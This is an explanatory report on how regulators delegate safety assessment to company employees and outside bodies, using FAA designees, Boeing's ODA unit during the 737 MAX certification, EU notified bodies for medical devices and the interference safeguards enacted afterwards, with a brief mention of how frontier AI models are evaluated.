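# Safeguards that make delegated safety assessment trustworthy

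## What delegated safety assessment is and how it can fail

A delegated safety assessment is a safety judgement that a regulator relies on but someone else makes. Whoever makes it, called the assessor, may work for the regulated company or for an outside body that the company hires. In the United States, an engineer employed by an aircraft maker can approve a design on the government's behalf. In the European Union, a private certification firm decides whether a new heart valve meets the rules before it goes on sale. A designee is a person or organisation that a regulator has formally authorised to make findings in its name.

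Delegation differs from a manufacturer's ordinary testing because a designee's finding counts as the regulator's own, whereas the regulator can disregard the manufacturer's tests. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, therefore expects a company that acts for it to use "the same care, diligence, judgment, and responsibility" as the agency would. The difficulty is that the company whose product is being assessed usually pays the assessor's salary or fee. As safeguards, regulators keep some decisions for themselves, limit the company's influence over assessors, repeat part of the work, and can withdraw the delegated authority.

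### Why regulators delegate

The main reason for delegating is a shortage of staff. The FAA says it lacks the resources for all the certification work that a growing industry generates, so it gives routine tasks to designees and keeps its own staff for safety-critical questions and new technology. The other reason is that the mechanics, doctors, engineers and pilots who know the subject already work in industry.

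The FAA's *Aviation Safety Oversight and Certification Workforce Plan* for 2026 lists 8,452 designees at the end of 2025, against 7,477 employees in the agency's whole aviation safety branch. To take the work back, the FAA would have to hire many of the same people away from the firms they now assess. It already struggles to recruit from that pool. Its safety staff are 46 years old on average when they join, because the jobs require long experience, and it offers some inspectors $25,000 to take posts in places where vacancies are hard to fill.

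A regulator that delegates safety assessment still needs staff to choose the designees and oversee them. The US Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the FAA had no comprehensive process for determining how many employees it needed to oversee the companies acting on its behalf (*FAA Lacks an Effective Staffing Model and Risk-Based Oversight Process*, 2015).

### Three forms of delegation

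The simplest form of delegation is the individual designee, such as the Designated Engineering Representative, an engineer who approves technical data for the FAA. Under *Certification of Representatives* in the eCFR, the online code of US federal regulations, the agency selects these engineers from qualified applicants. Some work for a manufacturer and others are independent consultants. The FAA can end a designation for any reason it considers appropriate. If the designation required an employer's recommendation, that employer can also end it by written request, and it lapses if the engineer leaves the company.

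In the second form, the regulator authorises a company to run a unit of its own employees as designees. The American version is the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), and the employees who make findings under it are called unit members. The FAA had 72 ODAs at the end of 2025, of which Boeing's is the best known. The FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review* (2024), written by a panel that Congress ordered, reported that the Boeing unit had over 1,000 people. They inspect parts, approve designs and witness tests. Boeing employs them, but when they do this work they are legally distinct from the company and must act independently of it.

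The eCFR's *Organization Designation Authorization* (ODA) limits a unit to the functions listed in an FAA-approved procedures manual and requires the company to give the unit's members enough authority to do the work. Congress tightened the selection of members after the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019. Under the U.S. Code, a company that designs aircraft, engines, propellers or appliances still picks each new member, but since January 2022 the FAA has had to approve the choice, normally within 30 days, and it may not delegate that approval to the company. Delegation to companies is likely to grow. The National Air Transportation Association, a trade group, reported in *FAA Updates ODA Procedures for Part 135* (2025) that the agency's newest order will eventually reduce the number of individual designees in favour of ODAs, because organisations are easier to manage than many separate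 people.

In the third form, the assessor is outside the company. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017) requires makers of all but the lower-risk medical devices to have an independent organisation, called a notified body, assess a device before they can sell it. A national authority designates and monitors these bodies (Article 35, in MedDeviceGuide's *Notified Bodies*). However, the manufacturer applies to a notified body "of its choice" under Article 53, which appears in Advisera's *Full text of EU MDR (Medical Device Regulation)*.

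| | Individual designee (US engineering representative) | Company unit (US ODA) | Outside body (EU notified body) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints | The FAA, sometimes on an employer's recommendation | The company selects; the FAA approves | A national authority designates the body; the manufacturer picks it for the job |
| Who pays | The employer, or clients if the designee is a consultant | The company | The manufacturer |
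| Who supervises | The FAA, and any employer | Company managers from day to day; the FAA oversees the unit | The body's own managers; the national authority monitors the body |
| Who can dismiss | The FAA; in some cases the employer, by letter | The FAA can rescind its approval; the company controls the job | The authority can withdraw the designation; the manufacturer can go elsewhere next time |

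In all three columns, the money comes from industry. The regulator can remove an assessor openly, by a formal act, while the company can act more quietly, for example by giving the assessor a poor pay review or not renewing a contract.

### How a delegated judgement goes wrong

Four kinds of failure recur, and someone setting up a scheme meets the safeguards against them in roughly the following order.

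A regulator must first decide what to delegate, and delegation is risky when a product is novel. An assessor makes a finding by comparing a product with a rule. If no rule fits because the product is so new, the assessor must first decide what would count as safe, and may either apply an old test that misses the new hazard or accept whatever criterion the company proposes. Deciding what counts as safe is a public decision, which a company employee or contractor has no mandate to make. The safeguard is retained authority, meaning that the regulator keeps some decisions for itself. Under the eCFR rules, no unit member may issue a certificate until the FAA has made any findings it reserved. The FAA can also write the missing rule. It did this for powered-lift aircraft, which take off like helicopters and cruise on wings, by issuing a special regulation on their pilots and operations to prepare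 for their introduction. These safeguards work only if somebody recognises that an item is novel, which was a decisive issue in the certification of the 737 MAX.

When a regulator delegates safety assessment to a company, the danger is that the company will pressure the employees who do the assessment. American law calls this interference. The FAA's *Updated Policy on Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) Holder Interference* (2024) defines it to include any act that a reasonable person would conclude was intended to influence or prejudice these employees' work. It also includes giving them other duties that conflict with that work, whatever the intention. An engineer who must both deliver a design by Friday and judge whether it complies is therefore subject to interference, even if no manager tries to influence the judgment. Reprisals against people who report interference also count.

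The FAA expert panel's review of Boeing, based on more than 250 interviews and seven surveys, suggests that this kind of pressure is hard to remove. The panel thought that Boeing's reorganisation of its unit's management had reduced the opportunities for interference, but that managers could still retaliate, particularly through salaries and furlough rankings. The evidence is mostly testimony, and Boeing supplied no figures on whether its reforms had worked, so the review is better evidence that unit members felt exposed than of how often pressure altered a finding. The usual safeguards are to stop assessors from reporting to managers who need the product approved, and to protect assessors who refuse an approval or go straight to the regulator.

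An outside body doesn't report to the manufacturer, but it depends on the manufacturer for business. A notified body known for strictness may lose its next contract to a more lenient competitor, and both sides can understand this without anyone making a threat. Consultants who serve as individual designees are in much the same position. European law blocks the most obvious form of shopping for a lenient assessor. Under Article 53, in Advisera's copy, a manufacturer may not apply to two notified bodies at once for the same assessment, and a body must tell the others when a manufacturer withdraws an application before the decision. Neither rule changes who chooses the assessor or who pays. More ambitious safeguards change these arrangements by having a regulator assign the assessor or by routing the fee through a common fund. Rotation requires an assessor to leave a client after a set time,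 and a cooling-off period requires a minimum wait before anyone moves between an assessor and a company it assesses.

The remaining failure develops slowly, at the regulator. An agency that delegates routine work also loses the practice through which its staff learned to judge such work. After some years, fewer of them can tell a sound finding from a weak one, and the agency ends up trusting its designees because it cannot check their work. It is hard to establish how far this has happened at the FAA. The FAA hired 338 safety inspectors in fiscal year 2025 and lost 424. At the end of that year, it had 57 non-supervisory inspectors for the manufacture of large transport aircraft, not counting engineers, compared with 1,000 or more people in Boeing's unit. FAA employees also told the expert panel that experienced colleagues who oversee Boeing were leaving. None of this proves that delegation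 caused the losses, and the agency points to competition from industry for the same people.

The safeguard most directly relevant to lost expertise is the re-check. Someone independent repeats part of an assessor's work to see whether the first result was right. Re-checks expose bad findings from any cause, and they keep the regulator's own staff in practice when those staff do the re-checking. Retained authority also helps keep staff in practice.

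Measures against bias do little to prevent failures caused by ignorance, and vice versa. A unit member whom no manager has ever pressured can still approve a flawed design if the hazard is unfamiliar, and a regulator with many experts can still receive slanted reports. The power to withdraw authority backs up both kinds of measures. The FAA describes a delegation as "a privilege and not a right", and it can suspend or end an ODA at any time.

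### What the safeguards depend on

Three groups assess the most capable general-purpose AI models today. Frontier developers, the companies that train these models, test their own systems. Private evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, test models or examine safety practices from outside. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* that most outside assessments rely on public information. When developers grant deeper access, they usually do so through custom contracts and can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Several of the paper's authors work for evaluators, so they know the subject but also have a stake in it.

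How well safeguards from aviation and medical devices would work in that setting depends on how far five conditions are met. The most basic is a written standard. A unit member checks compliance with a regulation, using procedures that the FAA approved before the unit began work. Without a written standard, a second assessor who reaches a different answer has shown only that two people disagree. Interference is also harder to prove, because nobody can say what the assessor would have found without it. A regulator that withdraws a licence for poor work will also struggle to defend its decision.

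The regulator must also be able to repeat the work, which requires both access and skilled staff. American rules give the FAA broad access. It may inspect a company's facilities, products and records "at any time and for any reason", and the company must keep the data behind each of its unit's determinations. But an agency can make little use of such access if it has no skilled staff free to carry out inspections.

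There must also be several qualified assessors. Rotation requires a second firm, and a regulator that depends on a single assessor can hardly dismiss it. When the EU's medical device regulation took effect in 2021, very few notified bodies had been designated and bottlenecks followed, according to the Council of the EU. The total has since reached 51. Assessors that are units within a company are especially hard to replace. An ODA is not transferable, so if the FAA suspends one, a rival unit cannot simply take it over, and the work either falls back on the agency or stops. Suspension therefore burdens the regulator as well as the company.

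Re-checks in particular need many comparable items. The FAA's figures include 449,271 medical examinations of pilots and other aviation personnel and 2,320 medical designees, or nearly 200 examinations for each designee. With that many, a regulator can repeat a sample and estimate how often a given doctor errs. A company that certifies one new aircraft type in a decade offers no such sample, although the thousands of smaller findings within that project may. The FAA's newer method for supervising ODAs also needs a track record, because a function with no history gives the agency little evidence for deciding how closely to watch it. The FAA's *Questions and Answers (Q&A)* (2025) explains that the agency rates each authorised function by the severity of a failure and by the number of corrective actions still open, then uses the rating to set the minimum amount of surveillance.

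Finally, the assessor needs a legal status. Because a unit member acts for the government, the U.S. Code makes it unlawful for a supervisor at a maker of large transport aircraft to interfere with that person's work, and a supervisor who does so personally faces a civil penalty. The same status lets the FAA rescind its approval of a unit member at any time. The member may appeal within the agency, but no court can review the decision. An assessor without such a status is protected only by general employment law, a contract or the employer's policy, and holds no government authority that the regulator could withdraw.

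## Deciding what the regulator keeps for itself

The usual candidates for retained authority are features so new that no tested rule covers them, features whose failure could kill people, and questions on which experts disagree. American aviation law has procedures for new features and for disputes. When no adequate standard exists for a new feature, the FAA can issue "special conditions", criteria meant to give the same level of safety (Elias, 2021, *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*). Under the U.S. Code's *Issuance of certificates*, anyone affected by a designee's action can ask the FAA to reconsider it. The agency can also reopen the matter on its own initiative, and it must change or reverse an action that it finds unreasonable.

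A regulator can also keep the right findings at first and delegate them later. When the FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX, it initially kept the findings that mattered most. It later delegated them to Boeing on the recommendation of an engineer who did not know that the design had changed.

### How the FAA gave up its review of MCAS

Boeing applied in 2012 to certify the 737 MAX as a variant of an aircraft that the FAA had first approved in 1967. The MAX had larger engines, mounted further forward and higher on the wings, which tended to raise the nose further when the aircraft was already flying nose-high, bringing it closer to a stall. To counter this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). It pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, and relied on one sensor at a time to measure the angle between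 the wing and the oncoming air. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor readings made MCAS repeatedly push down the noses of two aircraft until they crashed, killing 346 people.

Three official bodies reconstructed the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX. The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (2020) compiled a timeline. Experts from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities wrote the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). Democratic staff wrote the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the harshest of the three about motives. The accounts agree on most of the sequence of events.

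In mid-2013 Boeing employees worried that presenting MCAS as a new function would bring "greater certification and training impact", according to minutes that the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure obtained. They decided to describe it outside the company as an addition to speed trim, an existing function that also moved the stabiliser. A Boeing employee authorised to act for the FAA agreed. Insurance Journal (2020) reported that two lines in a set of 482 briefing slides for the agency dealt with MCAS.

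Boeing denies hiding anything and told the committee that its employees had repeatedly described MCAS to the FAA by name and as a "new" system. The committee's staff accept that Boeing disclosed the software but object to how it did so. This distinction matters when designing a scheme, because a company can disclose a feature truthfully and still give the regulator no reason to look at it closely.

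Meanwhile the FAA was delegating more of the project to Boeing. In late 2013 it had delegated 28 of 87 certification plans, which set out how a company will show that each part of an aircraft meets the rules. That rose to 79 of 91 by November 2016 and all 91 by March 2017, according to The Columbian's *Inspector General report details how Boeing played down MCAS*. The Joint Authorities Technical Review put the initial share higher, at about 40%.

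The FAA did not delegate the assessment of MCAS at first. Two safety analyses, one for the stabiliser and one for the automatic flight controls, covered most of what the agency needed to know about the system. In April 2015 the FAA delegated several other documents in the stabiliser plan but kept the safety analysis. It also kept the analysis for the automatic flight controls. This would be an example of retained authority working if the arrangement had lasted.

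Until March 2016, MCAS could operate only at high speed, in conditions that airline flights rarely meet, and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. Boeing's test pilots had found that the MAX handled poorly near a stall at lower speeds, so that month the company's managers approved a version that also worked at those speeds and could move the stabiliser by 2.5 degrees. Boeing's revised hazard assessment classed an unwanted activation as catastrophic if the pilot took more than ten seconds to react. Boeing assumed that pilots would react within four seconds, although one of its test pilots had taken more than ten in a simulator in 2012. Boeing did not submit the revised assessment to the FAA.

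The FAA then delegated to Boeing the approval of the two analyses it had kept. Boeing submitted the stabiliser analysis in November 2016, and in December the FAA accepted it and delegated its approval. In January 2017 the FAA rejected the other analysis because some information needed correcting, and at the same time delegated approval of the corrected version. These were the first formal safety assessments of MCAS the agency had received, according to AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data* (2020). The FAA engineer who recommended the delegation told the inspector general that he had not known about MCAS's increased power. The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017.

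### Why the change did not return to the agency

The FAA's test pilots knew about the more powerful MCAS and flew the aircraft with it in the last months of certification. The engineers responsible for its safety assessment did not learn of the change, and nobody had the job of telling them.

Boeing's chief project engineer told the House committee's staff that the certification plans would have to be updated after a change like the one to MCAS, but the Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing had not updated them. Many of the documents were revisions of those for the previous 737, so the description of MCAS was scattered among several of them. The review team doubted that FAA staff could have learned the system's inputs or limits from what Boeing submitted. The FAA was also paying more attention to other systems; according to AIN, it had treated the engines, spoilers and landing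 gear as the high-risk items.

These lapses stemmed from a weakness in the procedure itself. Gates (2021), in *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight*, reported from a later audit by the Department of Transportation OIG that the FAA relied on the manufacturer to identify significant changes, and that Boeing did not flag MCAS as one. The OIG concluded that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process. That process therefore allowed the FAA to delegate the most important review in the project to Boeing on the basis of outdated information.

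The Joint Authorities Technical Review believed that if the FAA had kept the work, its involvement would probably have led to a safer design. FAA staff write "issue papers" to work through unusual questions in a certification. They wrote 88 on the MAX, but none specifically on MCAS. The team thought that writing one would probably have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the surface pilots use to raise and lower the nose. The team already knew how the aircraft had crashed when it made this judgement, but the judgement is still plausible, because the danger lay in how far and how often the software could move the stabiliser, and an engineer with the full design could have worked that out.

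### What Congress changed in 2020

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020 limits what the FAA may delegate on large transport aircraft. Under the U.S. Code, the agency may not delegate a finding of compliance on a "critical system design feature", or the review of its safety assessment, until it has "reviewed and validated" the underlying assumptions about human behaviour. A feature is critical if its failure, alone or combined with others, could have hazardous or catastrophic results. If this had been law in 2016, the FAA would have had to examine the four-second assumption before delegating either analysis of MCAS.

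The limit is narrow. Once the FAA has validated the assumptions, it may delegate the rest, and it may skip validation altogether if it decides that the matter is a routine task. The provision does not require the agency to publish how often it uses that exception. Novel features come under the limit only if their failure could be hazardous or catastrophic, and the company usually makes the first estimate of that. The Joint Authorities Technical Review had recommended a stricter rule, under which applicants would report any functional change as early as possible, whatever its preliminary hazard rating.

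Section 105 of the Act comes closer to that recommendation. An applicant must give the FAA safety-critical information even when the agency has delegated the related finding. This includes the workings and failure modes of any system that can operate critical flight controls without a command from the crew, as MCAS could. The applicant must also report later changes that would materially alter what it submitted, and the FAA must set milestones for checking whether a changing system has become novel or unusual. These duties fill a gap left by another provision of the U.S. Code, under which applicants certify that the design data they submit show compliance. That certification does not cover data a company does not submit, and Boeing had treated one of its failure analyses as an internal document.

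An earlier law had told the FAA to "delegate fully" each function in a company's approved manual unless an inspection or investigation showed a need for limits. The Act replaced that wording with a duty to inspect delegated functions regularly, according to amendment notes in the U.S. Code. The ban on interference with unit members comes from the same Act.

By 2026 the reforms were only partly complete. The limit on delegation was in force, but the FAA had not finished revising the Changed Product Rule, which decides how much of a modified aircraft it examines afresh. The rule requires a company to assess only the parts it changes and the areas those changes affect. The Department of Transportation OIG made 14 recommendations in its 2021 audit and still listed two as open in June 2026. One was to update the Changed Product Rule to deal with new technology in old designs. The other concerned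 the procedures of the FAA group that evaluates how pilots will operate an aircraft. In 2016 that group had agreed to remove MCAS from the crew manual without knowing about the redesign. Both open recommendations therefore relate directly to how the FAA missed the change. Airways' *FAA Restores Boeing Authority* describes how Boeing regained the right to sign off finished 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, which is separate from approving a design.

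### A rule for sorting findings

The Joint Authorities Technical Review could not tell how Boeing and the FAA chose which items to bring to the agency's Boeing office. It noted that other aviation authorities publish guidelines for choosing items, typically based on how critical and novel an item is and on past experience.

The EU's medical device regulation uses similar criteria. As adopted in 2017, it requires the notified body to send a panel of experts its assessment of the clinical evidence for the riskiest implants. The panel decides whether to give an opinion by considering the novelty of the device, its possible effect on health and any rise in serious incidents with similar products. The notified body may depart from the opinion if it gives reasons. Like the 737 MAX, a modified version of an existing product can get lighter treatment. Manufacturers can skip the panel for a new version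 of a device they already sell, but only if they satisfy the notified body, which is an outside organization, that the change does not worsen the balance of benefit and risk.

A regulator can turn these criteria into a working rule by also asking whether anyone could correct a wrong finding before it did harm.

| Question | Reasons to keep the finding | Reasons to delegate it |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | No existing test fits, or the item does something that its predecessors did not | The item and its use are familiar |
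| Severity | A failure could kill or seriously injure people | A failure would be a nuisance or a cost |
| Reversibility | Harm would come before anyone could step in | The error would show itself in time to correct it |
| Past accuracy of the assessor | No record on this kind of item, or re-checks have found serious errors | Re-checks have confirmed earlier findings on similar items |

The regulator should keep any finding about a novel item, at least until it has settled what test applies. It should also keep findings where a failure would be severe and nobody could reverse it in time. In the remaining cases, the assessor's past accuracy should determine whether the regulator delegates the finding and how closely it watches. Past accuracy should not override novelty, because a good record on familiar items is weak evidence about unfamiliar ones. A finding should also go to the regulator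 whenever qualified people disagree about it, including two of the regulator's own staff.

MCAS as it stood in April 2015 shows how the rule works. Boeing had used an earlier MCAS on a military tanker, but that version used at least two sensors, moved the stabiliser only once per activation and let the pilot override it by pulling back on the controls. The version on the MAX had none of these protections, so it counts as novel. The potential consequences were also severe, since a Boeing test pilot had already called an unwanted activation "catastrophic". The only remedy in flight was for the crew to respond correctly within seconds, and Boeing's unit had no track record with this use of the stabiliser on an airliner. Each of these answers is a reason for the FAA to keep the finding, as it did.

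The rule also needs to cover later changes. When the regulator sorts an item, it should write down the few facts its decision depends on. For MCAS these would have been the 0.6-degree limit, the restriction to high speeds, the reliance on a single sensor and the four-second reaction time. If any of them changed, the item would go back for sorting, whether or not the company considered the change significant. The redesign of March 2016 altered the first two. The item would have returned to the FAA that spring, and nobody could have delegated the safety analyses in December or January until an engineer had reviewed the new version.

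The regulator's staff should also have to report design changes, since the FAA's test pilots knew about the redesign. Before releasing a retained item, an official should have to confirm that the recorded facts still match the current design. In December 2016 that check might have taken one telephone call. The list of recorded facts has to be short, because a large aircraft changes constantly over five years of certification, and a regulator that recalled every altered item would soon be doing all the work itself.

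### Authority that exists only on paper

Critics can object that retained authority is worthless to a regulator without the expertise to use it. After the crashes, the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, told Congress that the agency "retains strict oversight authority", according to Fox Business' *FAA delegated portions of Boeing’s Max Jet review to company*. That was legally true, but the Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the FAA office overseeing Boeing had 45 people, against about 1,500 in Boeing's unit. Only 24 of the 45 were engineers, some of them possibly new to the work, and the office had two technical staff for each of Boeing's aircraft programmes. The review also found that the FAA's certification staff included very few specialists in human factors, the study of how people interact with machines. The agency needs that expertise to validate assumptions about human behaviour,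 as the 2020 Act requires.

Events after the first crash also support the objection. In January 2019 the FAA began its first detailed analysis of MCAS. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, the draft report, dated February 2019, identified gaps in the information Boeing had supplied but no breach of the rules. The aircraft kept flying until the second crash in March. Access to the design was not enough, partly because the reviewers were looking for violations and an aircraft can be dangerous without breaking any rule.

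One reply is that delegation helps cause the ignorance. The Joint Authorities Technical Review suggested that FAA engineers may have lacked technical insight into the MAX because they had been so little involved. In 2017, the agency's staff unions had warned management about the safety effects of taking FAA engineers off the critical path, the sequence of steps a project cannot finish without. *Aircraft Certification “Transformation”* (2019) records that the unions also disputed the claim that the agency lacked resources. The unions had an interest in keeping the work, but their argument fits what the review suggested. If they were right, a regulator that waits for expertise before keeping any findings for itself may never gain that expertise.

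The FAA also showed in 2020 that it could do this work. When it recertified the MAX, it kept the compliance findings on the design changes instead of delegating them to Boeing's unit, as HSToday reported. It also made Boeing document how the changes affected the speed trim system and the safety of the aircraft. But the fleet was grounded for 20 months, several outside investigations had already identified the problems, and the whole industry was watching. The episode is good evidence that a regulator can judge a few critical items when it concentrates its staff on them, but it does not show that the FAA could do the same on every project.

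A shortage of staff is a strong objection to the regulator keeping a long list of findings, but a much weaker one to its keeping a short list. Twenty-four engineers could not have reviewed 91 certification plans properly, but they could have reviewed two safety analyses. The Joint Authorities Technical Review wanted the FAA to hire enough experienced engineers that a shortage never limited its decisions to keep a finding. Until a regulator has that many, it can borrow specialists from other agencies or make the applicant wait. Waiting is expensive for the company, but if the regulator automatically delegates whenever it lacks staff, it will give up the hardest questions first.

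## Separating company assessors from line management

When the FAA delegates a finding to Boeing, a Boeing employee called a unit member makes it. If they find that a part does not comply, the company may have to redesign the part, repeat a test or deliver an aircraft late. To allow for such findings, American rules divide the work between two roles. The company's engineers prepare the "showing", the tests and analyses meant to prove that a design meets a regulation. The unit member then decides, on the FAA's behalf, whether the showing is good enough. A programme manager can argue with that decision but has no authority to make it. The manager may still influence the unit member's next assignment, appraisal and pay, and placing unit members in a separate unit is meant to prevent this.

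### How a separate unit works

An administrator, also a company employee, runs the unit and deals with the FAA about its schedules and problems. Administrators need to be senior enough to resist a production manager, and their post must not depend on production going well. According to the House Transportation Committee, Boeing's lead administrator during the 737 MAX's certification was a vice president in the commercial airplanes division, which built the aircraft. In 2021 Boeing separated the unit's administration from the business divisions and the design engineers. In 2024 the FAA's expert panel found that the administration was under the chief aerospace safety officer, a post Boeing had created in 2021. Boeing had also appointed an ombudsperson, a neutral adviser unit members can go to with work-related concerns.

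Moving the unit does not by itself change who controls its members' careers. The company's power over appointments is now limited, because the FAA must approve each new member at aircraft and engine makers. PolicyRisk's *FAA Refines Aircraft Safety Approval Handbook* reports that the order now governing these units, the FAA's *Organization Designation Authorization Procedures* (2025), also assigns FAA advisers to unit members at companies that hold type certificates (the agency's approvals of complete designs). An adviser gives a unit member a contact outside the company before any dispute begins.

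Under the federal regulation reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Responsibilities of an ODA Holder*, the company must ensure that no conflicting duties "or other interference" affect a unit member's delegated work, but its list of company responsibilities does not mention appraisal or pay. The FAA treats a pay cut or an unwanted transfer as a reprisal if it punishes someone for reporting interference, but that protection applies only after the harm, and somebody has to prove the motive. A stronger design would have the unit's own managers set pay and write appraisals.

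The FAA's 2024 notice on interference also requires senior managers to sign a statement that they will "protect ODA UMs [unit members] from actions that constitute interference". They must acknowledge that the FAA may investigate changes to a member's pay, duties, location or job security. The signature makes it hard for an executive to plead ignorance later, but it does little to change what the executive is paid to achieve. The expert panel calculated that product safety made up about 4% of Boeing's annual incentive award for 2022, although the formula may have changed since.

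### What the law counts as interference

The FAA's definition of interference comes from Section 44742 of Title 49 of the U.S. Code, reproduced by FindLaw. Under the statute, pressure on a unit member counts as interference only if it involves "blatant or egregious statements or behavior", such as threats or harassment, that a reasonable person would see as an attempt to improperly influence the member's work. The definition also covers "the presence of non-ODA unit duties or activities that conflict" with the delegated work, regardless of intent.

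The phrase "blatant or egregious" sets a demanding standard. A manager who calmly mentions the delivery date at every meeting may influence a finding without doing anything blatant or egregious. The FAA's notice paraphrases the statute but omits those words, so it appears to cover milder pressure. The difference matters most to individual managers, because the personal penalty is based on the statute. A supervisor facing that penalty could argue that the pressure was too mild to count, even if the company had broken FAA rules by allowing it.

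Conflicting duties are easier to prove, because an investigator can read them in a work plan. Aviation Week's *New Protections In Place For FAA Designees* gives the example of Boeing's edict, during the development of the MAX, to minimise training on a new product. A unit member working under that instruction has a reason to find that a new system needs little training, even if nobody mentions the finding. The statute allows companies to assign unit members other work unless it conflicts with their certification duties, so somebody has to decide when it does. Elias's summary, that the law forbids assigning them any work unrelated to certification, is too broad.

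The clearest conflict of interest arises when an engineer approves a design he or she worked on. The Department of Transportation's inspector general confirmed in 2021 that this had happened at Boeing and warned that it "may not provide enough independence", as World of Aviation reported. The same audit concluded that the ODA programme did not prevent conflicting duties, according to AIN's *Transportation IG Sees Continuing Oversight Weakness at FAA* (2021). The audit appeared two months after Congress passed the ban and well before the FAA's first notice on applying it, so it describes the problem the ban was meant to solve.

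The ban applies only to supervisors at companies that have an ODA and manufacture large transport aircraft. Supervisors who break it face a personal civil penalty for each violation, and the section refers to the general penalty provision of aviation law for the amount. The ban does not cover colleagues who are not supervisors, or supervisors at companies that make only engines or parts. The FAA's notice fills part of this gap by requiring every company with an ODA to prevent interference, but under the notice the agency acts against the company, by fining it or suspending its authority.

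### The yearly anonymous question

Managers rarely pressure assessors in writing, so the FAA's 2024 notice also requires each company to conduct an anonymous survey each year asking every unit member whether they have experienced or know of any unreported interference. The FAA team that oversees the company reviews the results. The notice was due to expire in September 2025. The FAA had said it would move the policy into its next order, and the order it issued that October includes protections against interference.

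The question is good at exposing problems that people experience but do not formally report. If a company has received no complaints all year and 30 of its unit members answer yes, its complaint system is not working. Asking the question every year can also show whether one site is getting worse. The answers cannot be used to count incidents, because ten people may all know about the same argument. The question will also miss conflicting duties that people now see as a normal part of the job.

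Fear makes the survey undercount interference. Suppose that 20 people in a unit of 100 know of unreported interference, but half of them are afraid to say so. The survey will show 10%, the same as in a unit where only ten people know of interference and all ten say so. The undercount is probably largest where managers are most threatening, so low figures are least reliable in the worst units. Boeing employees told the expert panel that they distrusted the anonymity of Speak Up, the company's internal reporting portal, and they may well distrust a confidential survey run by the company too.

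An ODA unit can have as few as two members, and in a unit that small a single yes practically identifies who gave it. Large units have the same problem once a company breaks down the results by site and specialism. An outside firm could collect the answers and withhold results for very small groups, and the FAA could pool the answers from small companies. Any company that reports the share of yes answers should also report how many people did not reply.

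The FAA has also weakened the requirement to act on the answers. Its 2022 and 2023 notices required a full investigation if the anonymous answers pointed to unreported interference. In its 2024 notice, the FAA called that requirement an error and told the company to evaluate the data instead. There is a practical case for the change, since it is hard to investigate an anonymous report of interference without trying to find out who made it. But a company that receives alarming answers now has no specific duty to investigate them, unless the FAA's yearly review prompts one.

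### What unit members have reported

The best-known figures on pressure come from a survey Boeing carried out in November 2016, at the height of the MAX's certification. A whistleblower gave it to the House Transportation Committee. Of the more than 520 unit members who took part, 39% said they had perceived undue pressure, the older name for this kind of interference. Of those, 80% had experienced it more than once. DeFazio and Larsen, the congressmen who led the committee's investigation, also noted that 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

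Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, answered that 97% of those surveyed understood how to report pressure. That is little reassurance, because people can know the procedure and still be afraid to use it. In their comments, respondents named high workload, schedule pressure and the dual role of unit member and company expert among the causes of pressure. None of these requires a threat, which supports Congress's decision to include conflicting duties in the definition.

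The survey measured perceived pressure and cannot establish how many findings changed as a result. Bloomberg noted that it covered employees working on a range of airliners, not only the MAX. If Boeing invited the whole unit of about 1,500 people, roughly a third replied. People with a grievance may have been more likely to answer, and the most frightened less likely, so the true share could be higher or lower than 39%. Even so, two years before the first crash, about 200 employees had told Boeing about pressure.

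Later results look better, but the three exercises asked about different things, so they do not form a trend. Between May and July 2021 the FAA questioned Boeing employees itself, and 35% of those interviewed raised conflicts of interest or a lack of independence, according to Aviacional Día (2021). The FAA wrote to Boeing that the company's culture seemed to make it harder for unit members to speak openly with the agency. Stars and Stripes (2021) reported Boeing's reply that it took the matter seriously and was still improving its safeguards. In 2022 an outside firm surveyed the unit for Boeing. Aviation Week reported that confidence in speaking up had risen since earlier surveys, though nearly 25% still felt some trepidation about raising safety concerns. People may also answer a regulator's interviewer differently from a company questionnaire. Together, the exercises support only the conclusion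 that a sizeable minority felt exposed each time.

### Whether the reforms worked

The FAA's expert panel made the fullest attempt to find out, between March 2023 and February 2024. It interviewed FAA staff and Boeing employees, from assembly workers to a board member, for at least an hour each. It also classified the answers in existing surveys by Boeing and two of its unions as positive or negative, but did not run its own survey. Some interviewees said Boeing's legal staff had briefed them beforehand, which may have made them more guarded. The panel usually wrote that "some" people had described a problem, without giving a number.

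The panel heard that raising concerns could limit unit members' careers, in addition to the continuing risk to their pay and furlough rankings. Some said that their managers had begun to treat them differently or had made changes to their assignments that they hadn't requested. Retaliation of this kind is hard to detect because a manager can nearly always give another reason for it.

The panel also looked at safety culture, the habits and attitudes that determine whether people put safety first when nobody is checking. It found a disconnect between Boeing's senior managers and the rest of the company. Many employees could not describe the company's safety-culture programme, and employees in all roles doubted that its new safety system would last. Training records showed how many people had finished the courses but not what they had learned. A unit's independence depends partly on these attitudes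 because its members work every day with colleagues outside the unit.

In two enforcement cases, the FAA (2020) alleged that managers outside Boeing's unit had put undue pressure on its members in South Carolina, first between September 2018 and May 2019 and again during the inspection of a 787 in February 2020. The agency proposed penalties of $1.25 million. Boeing settled the cases for $1.21 million, according to Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. In both cases, the FAA found that the unit members had still made sure the aircraft were safe before certifying them.

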